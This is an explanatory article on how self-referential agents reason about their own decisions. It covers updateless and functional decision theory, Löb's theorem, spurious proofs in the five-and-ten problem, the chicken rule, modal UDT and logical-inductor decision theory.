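# Agents that reason about their own decisions as logical facts: fixed points, updateless decision theory and commitments

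## What does it mean to treat your own decision as a logical fact?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given what it believes and wants. The textbook method is to list the available actions, work out what would happen after each, and take the one with the best expected result. This treats the choice as an open variable and the outcome as a function of it. From about 2009, a group of writers, most of them on the online forum LessWrong or at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, began to study agents that don't fit this picture. Their agent is a deterministic program that runs inside the world it reasons about and can read its own source code. Its code and input determine what it will do, so its choice is already a fact even if nobody has worked it out yet, just as the sum of a column of numbers is fixed before anyone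 adds them up.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which for him is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, so he can compare what different inputs would produce. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Which action she takes is a fact about that environment, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what it means for her action to be better than the others.

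### A program inside a program

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) puts Emmy's situation into code as two programs, which later work calls A() and U(). A() is the agent, and it returns a number that represents an action. U() is the whole world. It calls A() somewhere in its code and returns the agent's payoff. Neither program contains randomness, and A() has the source code of both. The task is to write A() so that U() returns as high a number as possible in many different worlds, without knowing beforehand which one A() will face.

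The statement "A() = 1" is about the output of a particular piece of code, so it is a mathematical statement, just like one about the sum of the first hundred primes. It is either true or false, and deliberation doesn't change which. Yet the agent can't simply look the answer up. If A() tries to find its own output by running A(), it will never answer, because it would have to complete a full run of itself first. Cleverer methods have a limit too. Suppose A() contained a subroutine guaranteed to report A()'s output correctly in advance. A programmer could add a line that makes A() return something other than the report, and the guarantee would fail. This argument doesn't apply to a program that thinks for an hour and then returns 1 regardless, because anyone can predict its output by reading its last line, but that program's thinking has no effect on its output. When the output does depend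 on the thinking, whatever the agent learns about its choice while choosing helps determine that choice.

The agent's position is one of logical uncertainty: uncertainty about a statement that logic or computation has already settled but that the agent has not yet worked out. The standard illustration is a remote digit of π. Nobody has computed the digit in decimal place 10^100. Someone forced to bet on it would sensibly give each of the ten candidates a probability of one in ten, although nine of them are mathematically impossible. With a coin toss that one has not seen, an observation is missing. Here only calculation is missing, and ordinary probability theory makes no allowance for that, since its rules give every theorem probability 1 from the start. (Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences while proofs are still coming in, are one attempt to fill the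 gap.)

A large difference between A() and the digit of π is that no one's beliefs affect the digit, while the agent's beliefs about A() are steps in the computation that A() performs, so they can help make themselves true or false.

### Two calls to the same function

Does any of this change what an agent should do? It does when the world runs the agent's computation more than once. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents, each of whom knows that the other is identical. They cannot communicate. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

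| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

As a world program this is very short:

```
def U():
    mine   = A()
    theirs = A()
    return payoff[mine, theirs]
```

Two calls to the same function return the same value, so the world can reach only two of the four cells.

Under causal decision theory, the agent should hold fixed whatever its act does not physically cause, and take the act with the best effects. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. The agent therefore defects whatever p is, and each copy gets 1.

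Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking that act. The agent's payoff is 2 given that it cooperates, since its copy does too, and 1 given that it defects, so it cooperates.

Soares and Fallenstein object that the causal calculation averages over impossible situations, in which one copy cooperates and the other defects. The objection doesn't depend on exact copying. Against an opponent that matches the agent's move 90% of the time, cooperation yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average and defection yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperation is better whenever the match rate is above 75%.

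In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a predictor runs the other computation. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes. An agent who conditions on the act expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from taking only B and $11,000 from taking both. A causal decision theorist replies that the money is already in the box or not, and that taking both adds $1,000 in either case.

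Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, writes the version with a perfect predictor as a program, in essence this one:

```
def U():
    box_b = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0    # the prediction
    if A() == 1:
        return box_b                      # take box B only
    return box_b + 1000                   # take both boxes
```

The first line calls A() before the agent acts, and nothing the agent does can affect that earlier call. But the agent runs the same function when it decides. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects what the other displays, but anyone who sees one answer 7336 to 6288 + 1048 expects the same answer from the other.

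The smoking lesion problem shows that a logical link of this kind is more than a correlation. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer $1,000,000. An agent who follows the simple evidential recipe doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. But the lesion doesn't contain a model of her or compute anything about her choice, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she should smoke here and take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Older repairs to evidential decision theory also lead her to smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that the same repairs lead her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

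The evidential recipe has a further weakness when the agent is a program that understands itself. If the agent is certain that it will not take an action, that action has probability zero, so the expected payoff conditional on taking it is undefined, or 0/0 as Demski and Garrabrant put it.

Many philosophers accept the causal advice anyway. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, defends taking both boxes even when both are transparent. It grants that people who take one box nearly always leave richer, but holds that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor ignores how the agent reasons and responds only to the action she expects, so any agent is free to be someone who predictably takes one box. Much of the disagreement is about what the advice is for. Soares and Fallenstein agree that a programmer who could rewrite one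 copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, after the copying and before the game, should make it defect, because the change would affect only one of the two calls to A(). An agent working out what A() returns can't change just one call, because its answer determines the result of both.

### The updateless proposal

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the first statement of what became updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai proposed that a decision algorithm should consider what follows from returning each possible output on a given input. Most directly, every program that calls the algorithm with that input receives the chosen output. Less directly, the choice also determines the output of any logically equivalent program, and partly determines the output of a program that, for example, returns only the first bit of the algorithm's answer. Dai treated the physical universe as another program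 that contains the algorithm. He left open how an agent could work out all these consequences, and assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply probabilities for them.

The other half of the proposal, which gives updateless decision theory (UDT) its name, is that an agent chooses a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. It follows the policy that looks best from the standpoint it had before observing anything, rather than choosing the best action given what it has just observed. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference with blackmail. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code has a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so an agent that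 reasons from that point pays. An agent that compares whole policies sees that the virus never comes out if its policy is to refuse, so it refuses. Informally, a UDT agent acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it learned what it now knows, and it counts everything that follows logically from its algorithm's having that output as a result of its choice. Several formal versions exist, but Soares and Fallenstein judged none of those available in 2014 fully satisfactory, largely because nobody had a good account of what would follow if an algorithm returned something it does not in fact return.

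### How a program can reason about itself

The programs above need access to their own text, and it may seem that no program could contain it, since a full quotation of a program inside itself would have to be as long as the whole. The way round this goes by the name of quining. The program stores a template once and uses it twice, first as data and then as instructions. In Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
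print(s % s)
```

The second line inserts the quoted template into its own gap, and the result is exactly the two lines shown. The program could perform any other operation on this text instead of printing it, so it can analyse its own source. The same technique works for sentences of arithmetic. By the diagonal lemma, for any property F that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence ψ for which it is provable that ψ holds if and only if ψ has property F.

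Reasoning about proofs needs a formal system, and the usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. "PA ⊢ p" means that PA proves p. Since a number can encode a proof, there is also a sentence of arithmetic according to which some number encodes a PA proof of p. This sentence is □p. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, stresses the difference: "PA ⊢ p" is a claim that people make about the system from outside, while □p is a sentence that the system itself can use in its proofs. Three rules govern the operator, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*:

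- Necessitation: if PA ⊢ p, then PA ⊢ □p.
- Distribution: PA ⊢ □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
- Iteration: PA ⊢ □p → □□p.

The list leaves out □p → p, "if p is provable, then p is true". Anyone who trusts PA believes every instance of this, but PA can prove an instance only when it also proves p. Martin Löb showed this in the 1950s, in answer to a question from the logician Leon Henkin. The result is Löb's theorem: if PA ⊢ □p → p, then PA ⊢ p.

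The proof assumes PA ⊢ □p → p and uses the diagonal lemma to get a sentence ψ with PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → p). In words, ψ is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then p". PA then proves each of the following.

1. □ψ → (□□ψ → □p). This comes from the left-to-right half of the equivalence, by necessitation and two uses of distribution.
2. □ψ → □□ψ, by iteration.
3. □ψ → □p, from lines 1 and 2.
4. □ψ → p, from line 3 and the assumption □p → p.
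5. ψ, because line 4 is just what ψ is equivalent to.
6. □ψ, from line 5 by necessitation.
7. p, from lines 4 and 6.

If p is a contradiction, written ⊥, then □p → p means that PA does not prove a contradiction, or in other words that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

For agents, the interesting case is when p is "A() = 1". *AI cooperation in practice*, by Slepnev (writing as Cousin it), describes a program A that looks for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it tries the same with 2, then with 3, and returns 0 if it finds no proof. His version limits the length of the proofs, which complicates the argument. Without the limit, the result follows from Löb's theorem. PA proves from the code that if "A() = 1" is provable, the program returns 1. This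 is □p → p, so PA proves p, and the program finds the proof and returns 1.

The modal fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, is a more general tool that covers whole families of such programs. It applies to any equation p ↔ F(p) in which every p in F(p) stands inside some □. Each such equation has a solution that doesn't contain p, and all its solutions are provably equivalent. A solution is called a fixed point of F because applying F leaves it unchanged up to equivalence. Without the condition on □, an equation may have no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or solutions that aren't equivalent, as with p ↔ p, which every sentence solves.

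Two examples show the theorem at work.

Suppose a theory proves *p ↔ □p*, which says that the sentence p is equivalent to its own provability. Then p is provable by Löb's theorem, because the equivalence includes □p → p. This rules out the case where p is false and unprovable, which the equivalence alone seems to allow.

A sentence p satisfying p ↔ ¬□p is equivalent to its own unprovability. Its fixed point is ¬□⊥, the statement that the system is consistent. A contradiction implies everything, so □⊥ implies □p, which implies ¬p by the equivalence. Hence p implies ¬□⊥. Conversely, □p implies □□p by iteration and □¬□p by the equivalence, and together these give □⊥. So if the system is consistent, p is not provable, and therefore p holds.

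### Stable decisions and good ones

Slepnev's program returns 1 only because it tries 1 first. If he had written it to try 2 first, the same argument would have led it to return 2. The payoffs don't affect the result. Even if U() were ten times as high for 2 as for 1, the program would still prove that it returns 1 and then return 1, so what it proved about itself would be true.

A decision is stable if the agent would still make it once it expects to make it. That is, the decision is a fixed point of the function that maps each expectation about the agent's act to the act the agent would choose given that expectation. A stable decision is good if it gives the agent more utility than the other stable decisions.

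A small example shows how the two differ. On Monday an agent predicts whether it will work on a hard problem on Tuesday, and it books a laboratory only if it predicts that it will work. Working is worth 4 with the laboratory and 0 without it. Resting is worth 1 in either case.

| Monday's forecast | Payoff for working | Payoff for resting | Tuesday's best act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work | 4 | 1 | Work |
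| Rest | 0 | 1 | Rest |

Either forecast would come true, and on Tuesday the agent would have no reason to act against it. But one is worth 4 and the other 1. Löb's theorem gave a single answer for the sentence p ↔ □p, and nothing comparable does so here. An agent that forecasts rest will be right every time, so checking its accuracy will never lead it to the better result.

The LessWrong post *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives a human example of this. People who think they are competent work to improve and become competent, while people who think they are incompetent don't bother, so both groups turn out to be right. The post suggests that the real decision is which fixed point would be most effective, but its author is not entirely convinced, because the idea lacks an account of logical counterfactuals (statements about what would follow if a program returned something it does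 not return). Such an account is needed even in the laboratory example. To prefer the forecast worth 4, the agent must compare it with the forecast worth 1, but the agent is a deterministic program, so it never makes one of those two forecasts.

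## How can a proof about your own action lead to a bad choice?

To choose well, an agent has to compare the action it will take with the actions it won't. Proof-based updateless decision theory makes this comparison with logical implication. The agent A(), which can read its own code and that of the world program U(), follows three steps:

1. For each action a, search for a PA proof of a sentence of the form "A() = a → U() = u", where u is a payoff.
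2. Record the u from that proof.
3. Return the action with the highest recorded payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, the text of U() is enough to prove "A() = 1 → U() = 1000000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1000", so the agent takes only box B. Nobody has to tell it where in the world its copies are. Soares and Fallenstein count this as an advantage because, if the predictor runs a disguised version of A(), the agent only has to find a proof about U() that identifies it as such.

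A proof about your own action can lead to a bad choice because, in logic, "p → q" is true whenever p is false. If an agent takes a $10 bill instead of a $5 bill, the statement "if I take the $5 bill, I get a million dollars" is therefore true. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, it also proves both "if the agent takes it, the agent gets nothing" and "if the agent takes it, the agent gets a million dollars." The agent's choice can then depend on which of these proofs it finds first.

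### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that looks reasonable and takes the $5. In outline:

```
def U():
    return 10 if A() == 10 else 5

def A():
    search for a proof of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        with x and y taken from 0, 5, 10
    if the search finds one with x > y:
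        return 5
    return 10
```

The agent falls back on $10 if its search finds no proof that $5 is better, and one would expect it to find none. Let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)", and suppose that PA proves P.

- A long enough search then finds a proof with x > y, so A() returns 5.
- U() returns 5 as well, which makes the first half of P true.
- A() doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is true because its premise is false.

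So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the two programs, so we can carry it out in PA, which therefore proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, so the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

This is called a spurious proof, meaning a proof that an action has a bad outcome which is valid only because the agent never takes the action. PA also proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10" from the code of U(). The two implications don't contradict each other, and together they entail that A() isn't 10. More reasoning won't correct the agent's choice, because what it has proved is true, and it never takes the $10, so it never sees what would happen if it did.

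### Which searches go wrong

The agent above is lopsided, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because finding a proof can only lead it to take the $5. A more even-handed agent would accept any proofs about the payoffs and take whichever action they showed to be better. Its choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. If it looks at short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the direct proofs from the code of U() are very short.

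That safety is fragile. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) adds a long computation to the branch of U() that returns 10. The direct proof that this branch is better has to include the computation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof can leave out the branch, so it stays about as short as before. A designer who has the agent start with the actions likely to have short proofs, which looks harmless, may therefore get the wrong action. If the long branch returns 0 instead of 10, the same agent may choose correctly, but for a spurious reason.

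In that post's main example, an agent receives proofs from a separate program, checks them, and takes an action if a valid proof shows it to be best. The program searches only for a proof of the statement that action 1 yields 5 and anything else yields at most 5. In fact, anything else would yield 10. If the program finds such a proof, the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Whoever selects the proofs can therefore lead the agent to a worse action, even though it accepts only valid ones.

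Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly when this happens for a simple class of agents. For each action, such an agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and records the first one that PA proves the action leads to. It checks for proofs using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program ever stops, and so whether a search for a given proof would succeed. The world is simple enough for PA to prove the true payoff of every action.

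The recorded payoff is then always either the true one or the first one on the list. If the agent records a false payoff, PA has proved two different payoffs for the same action. PA then proves that the agent doesn't take the action, so it also proves every payoff for that action, including the first one on the list.

If ties go to the $10 bill, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tests for the $10 bill is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tests for the $5 bill. Suppose it tests 0 first for the $10 bill and 5 first for the $5 bill. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, the agent records 0 for the $10 bill and 5 for the $5 bill, so it doesn't take the $10. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent won't take the $10, and the agent takes the $5. PA must be able to prove what the search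 order is, because the argument has to get from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find this proof before any other". If that step were always valid, PA could prove in the same way that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair in 2011, known as the chicken rule. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* he gives its original wording: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." The agent first checks, for each action, whether its formal system proves that it won't take that action. If so, it takes the action at once. Otherwise it searches for payoffs as before. Users of the rule describe the agent as playing chicken with the universe.

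The agent should never have to apply the rule. If PA proved "A() ≠ 10", the agent would return 10 and PA would have proved a falsehood. So as long as PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths about the numbers, it can't prove "A() ≠ 10". It also can't prove the spurious "A() = 10 → U() = 0", because it already proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10", and together they imply "A() ≠ 10". The agent is left with payoffs of 5 and 10, so it takes the $10.

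The post proves this way that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and the same proof works for the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents. More generally, if the formal system proves that some action is optimal, the agent takes it. This result covers only problems in which the system can prove a payoff for every action; when it can't, the algorithm gives up. In the comments, one participant calls the covered problems "fair" and concedes that there was no good account of even slightly unfair ones, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs.

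Benson-Tilsen shows that agents of the kind described above must play chicken to guarantee the best result when their designer knows the available actions and the possible payoffs, but not which payoff goes with which action. In that setting, playing chicken amounts to searching for the highest possible payoff first in every action's list. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take an action, the agent would record the highest payoff for it, and would then take some action that PA had proved it wouldn't take. If any action's list starts with a lower payoff, there is a world in which that action is the best and the agent never takes it.

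One problem with the rule is that it requires a halting oracle, which no real program can consult. Soares and Fallenstein find this forgivable in a definition of what it means to choose the best policy, rather than a practical algorithm. An earlier version avoided the oracle by searching only for proofs up to a certain length, but that limit was an arbitrary constant that nothing in the world program determined. Benson-Tilsen also objects that the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge on purpose, and adds that it isn't clear whether such an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

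The protection also covers only the agent's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply proof-based UDT to a program that always returns Low, and ask whether High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, would have been best for it. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returned Med, it would get 3. The procedure may therefore name Med as the best choice. No contradiction arises, because the program returns Low whatever the procedure concludes. They also ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

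### Modal UDT

A later version, modal UDT, needs no separate chicken rule. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it checks the actions in turn. It takes the first action it finds that provably leads to the outcome being considered. Since the agent's behaviour depends only on what is provable, one can write it as equations in provability logic and solve them with the modal fixed-point theorem.

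*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2017) starts from the equation A ↔ □(A → O), where A means that the agent acts and O means that it gets what it wants. The agent therefore acts if and only if there is a proof that acting brings about the outcome. O may itself depend on A.

| What the outcome O is | Solution for A | Does the agent act? | Does O hold? |
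| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always true | ⊤ | Yes | Yes |
| Always false | □⊥ | No | No |
| True if the agent acts | ⊤ | Yes | Yes |
| True if the agent doesn't act | □⊥ | No | Yes |

The sentence ⊤ is always true, and □⊥ is false if PA is consistent. The agent gets the outcome whenever that is possible.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's proof search has the same effect as the chicken rule. Let T say that the agent takes the $10, which is also the condition for getting $10. The agent starts with the best outcome, $10, and suppose it tests the $5 bill first. It checks whether PA proves "if I take the $5, I get $10". This is ¬T → T, which is equivalent to T. If PA proves it, the agent takes the $5, even though PA has proved that it takes the $10. If not, the agent tests the $10 bill, succeeds at once and takes it. So T holds exactly when PA doesn't prove T, or T ↔ ¬□T. The solution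 is ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. The agent does take the $10, but PA can't prove that it will.

Searching from the best outcome downwards has the same effect as the chicken rule, because a proof that the agent avoids an action would imply that the action leads to the best outcome, and the agent would then take it. If the agent tests the $10 bill first, PA can prove that it takes the $10. PA then also proves that taking the $5 would yield $10, which is spurious but harmless. In a comment on the post, the MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein gives the accurate general statement that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious implications.

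The main theorem about modal UDT covers problems in which the payoff provably depends only on the action, not on how the agent arrives at it. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares modal UDT on such a problem with any rival whose behaviour can be described in provability logic. Modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if it uses a true formal system that proves what the rival does and gets. It searches from the best outcome down, so it either stops at an outcome at least as good as the rival's, or reaches the rival's own action and outcome, proves that the action leads to the outcome, and takes the action. A comment on the post simplifies the condition, since PA with a strong enough statement of consistency is always sufficient.

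The condition about the formal system matters. The following example comes from *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

Assuming PA is consistent, an agent that returns 1 gets 10, but this agent returns 2 and gets 5. To see why, suppose it returned 1. PA would then prove "A() = 1 → U() = 10", and it would also prove "A() = 1", because it can verify that the required proof exists. So PA would prove that U() returns 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. An agent that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" immediately proves that returning 1 gives 10, so it returns 1.

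No single version of modal UDT is strong enough for every problem. For any given version, we can construct a problem that pays $10 to any agent that acts differently from how that version acts on this very problem, and $5 to any agent that acts the same. The payoff depends only on the action, but the chosen version always gets $5, while a program that blindly returns the other action gets $10. A version with stronger axioms can work out what the weaker one does and do the opposite, but we can construct the same kind of problem for the stronger version.

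The guarantee does not hold outside this class of problems. If a predictor searches for proofs about the agent, the payoff can depend on what is provable about the agent as well as on what the agent does. *pa 100 cannot always predict modal udt* finds that even a modified agent that moves to a stronger formal system at each stage of its search can do worse than one that always takes the same action.

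The theorem also doesn't prevent an opponent from exploiting the agent's skill at prediction. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The human can't simulate the agent but knows that it predicts well, so the human writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best reply to 9, so the human gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

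### What would have happened otherwise

The repairs protect the agent from certain proofs but don't explain why those proofs are irrelevant. The agent has to work out what would happen if it took the $10. If it provably takes the $5, this is a question about a logical counterfactual.

People can imagine a world much like this one in which the sun goes out. But there is no world in which a deterministic program returns a different answer from the one its code determines, because some law of logic or arithmetic would have to fail. Soares and Fallenstein ask which law that would be, and what else would fail with it. If the agent's output changed, a copy's output should presumably change too, and so should the output of a program that copies the agent 80% of the time. It is hard to say what should happen to a program that makes no reference to the agent but tends to agree with it. Soares and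 Fallenstein weren't sure that a satisfactory account of such hypotheticals was possible, and Demski and Garrabrant still listed the problem as open in 2019.

A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested discarding an implication if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its premise. Slepnev replied that one can rig a formal system so that this test gives the wrong answers, by making some proofs longer than others. Scott Garrabrant's conjecture also tied logical counterfactuals to proof length, and the program that pays 10 if PA is consistent is a counterexample to it. PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0" for this program without refuting the premise, since it can't prove that A() differs from 1. Yet *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* argues that returning 1 wouldn't really lead to a payoff of 0. The chicken rule wouldn't help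 here, as it removes only implications whose premise the system can refute.

Perhaps the agent doesn't need to suppose anything impossible. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under the supposition that a mathematical function has a different output, and he sees no obvious reason why the supposition should be a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead imagine that a different program is in its place, one that really does return the other action, which involves no logical contradiction. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that the optimality theorem for modal UDT already uses this standard, since it concerns whether another agent would have done better, although the agent itself decides by considering what follows from its own output.

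Replacement works well when the world has one clearly marked place for the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, the recommended action depends on whether we replace one copy or both, so we must first decide which parts of the world count as the agent. Nesov considered a similar construction in 2011 and concluded that anyone who can find all the instances of the agent in the world has already solved the problem. Benson-Tilsen grants that replacement would give the right payoffs in the simple worlds of the theorem, but wants to study agents that can use deduction to recognise their own copies.

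A more modest reply is that an agent can manage without a general theory of counterfactuals. It doesn't have to work out what would follow if π were 3, only to rank its actions correctly, and a false implication about an action does no harm if the agent rightly rejects that action anyway. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a related possibility, that there are no correct counterfactuals and agents invent them. They don't think this removes the puzzle, because people do something that works when they choose. People may think of something absurd when asked what would happen if they took the $5, such as that they would have to be blind. They still take the $10, because the absurd thought is about the action they have good reason to reject. The formal agent can have an equally absurd belief about the $10, which leads it to take the $5.

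## Does reasoning with probabilities avoid the problem?

Spurious proofs can mislead an agent that reasons only with proofs, and an agent that reasons with probabilities runs into closely related problems. An agent that is unsure of its own choice could give "A() = 10" a probability of 0.3, for example, and calculate the payoff it expects if that sentence is true. To do this, it needs sensible probabilities for statements that logic has already settled, and the related problems arise even when it has them.

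### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats such probabilities as prices. Every sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a reasoner posts a price for every sentence and has to buy or sell at that price, so a price of 75 cents is a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. In the standard example, by day n it has published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

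The other participants are traders, which are programs that each produce a list of buy and sell orders every day. A trader's running time on day n can't exceed some polynomial in n, so it can run longer each day, but this limit grows far more slowly than the number of possible proofs. Its orders may depend on past and current prices, but only continuously, so a small enough change in prices makes only a small change in the number of shares it orders.

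Many of the sentences a trader holds are still undecided, so Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

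Suppose the market keeps "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the proof comes out, and then gains 50 cents a day. Traders can also profit from sentences that PA never decides. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, then ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 under every permitted assignment. A market that offered such prices forever would not be a logical inductor.

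The algorithm that sets the prices combines a growing list of traders into one large trader, with a cap on what each may lose, and looks for prices at which the large trader cannot profit. A rule for adjusting prices shows that such prices exist. Given any list of prices, the rule raises the price of each sentence the large trader would buy and lowers the price of each one it would sell, in proportion to the size of the order, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. The orders vary continuously with the prices, so the adjusted prices do too, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the rule leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, and none of these can make money. The theorem doesn't locate the fixed point, so the algorithm tries lists of rational prices until it finds one that is close enough. The profit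 still available each day shrinks so fast that the total stays finite.

### A sentence about its own price

If the price of the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is 40 cents, the sentence is true and a share pays $1, so traders should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and they should sell. A trader who bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would therefore profit at any price. The continuity condition, which in effect lets traders see prices only to a finite precision, excludes this trader. Under it, anyone who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

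The same works for any threshold p strictly between $0 and $1. There is a new sentence of this kind each day, and its price on that day approaches p over time. If the price were more than some fixed distance below p on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days and gain at least 1 − p per share, because the sentence would be true each time. If it were that far above p infinitely often, the sentence would be false each time, and a trader could sell and gain more than p per share. Whether a given day's sentence is true therefore comes to depend on a difference between price and threshold that is too small for the traders to use. In provability logic, the sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is true but unprovable, whereas the market's price for its counterpart stays near p and so leaves its truth uncertain.

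### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of each sentence converges, and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The prices of theorems converge to $1, those of refutable sentences converge to $0, and sentences that PA can't decide converge to a price strictly in between. These results don't constrain the price on any particular day, because a reasoner could get the theorems right in the limit by waiting for each proof to appear.

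A more useful guarantee covers sequences of theorems. If a fast procedure lists theorems φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the price of φₙ on day n tends to $1, however long the proofs are. For example, a slow program may always output 0, 1 or 2 although PA can't prove this in general. PA can prove it for each input by running the program, so for large enough n, a logical inductor will be confident by day n that the output on the nth input is 0, 1 or 2, long before the run finishes. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it will give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10% for large n.

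But this guarantee is asymptotic too. It allows any finite number of bad days first, and the known bounds on how many are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, and they note that it doesn't decide what to think about. (The poor early beliefs also cause trouble for updateless decision theory, which has to choose a policy from some early standpoint.)

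### Conditioning on your own action

The obvious way to make decisions with a logical inductor is to adopt the evidential recipe and take the action a with the highest conditional expected utility:

E(U | A = a) = sum over u of u × P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a)

Conditioning on A = a means dividing by P(A = a), which causes trouble when that probability is close to zero. In market terms, a conditional probability is the price of a bet that is refunded if the condition turns out false. A trader can therefore make any bet conditional on an action the agent never takes without losing money.

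*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that this can lead an agent to take $5 when it could take $10. Suppose one trader in a logical inductor starts with most of the money. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 bill and nothing if it takes the $10 bill. No other trader has enough money to move the prices, so the agent takes the $5. The bet about the $5 bill was accurate, and the bet about the $10 bill is called off because the agent didn't take it. The trader therefore loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. So there is a logical inductor with which the agent's choice converges to $5.

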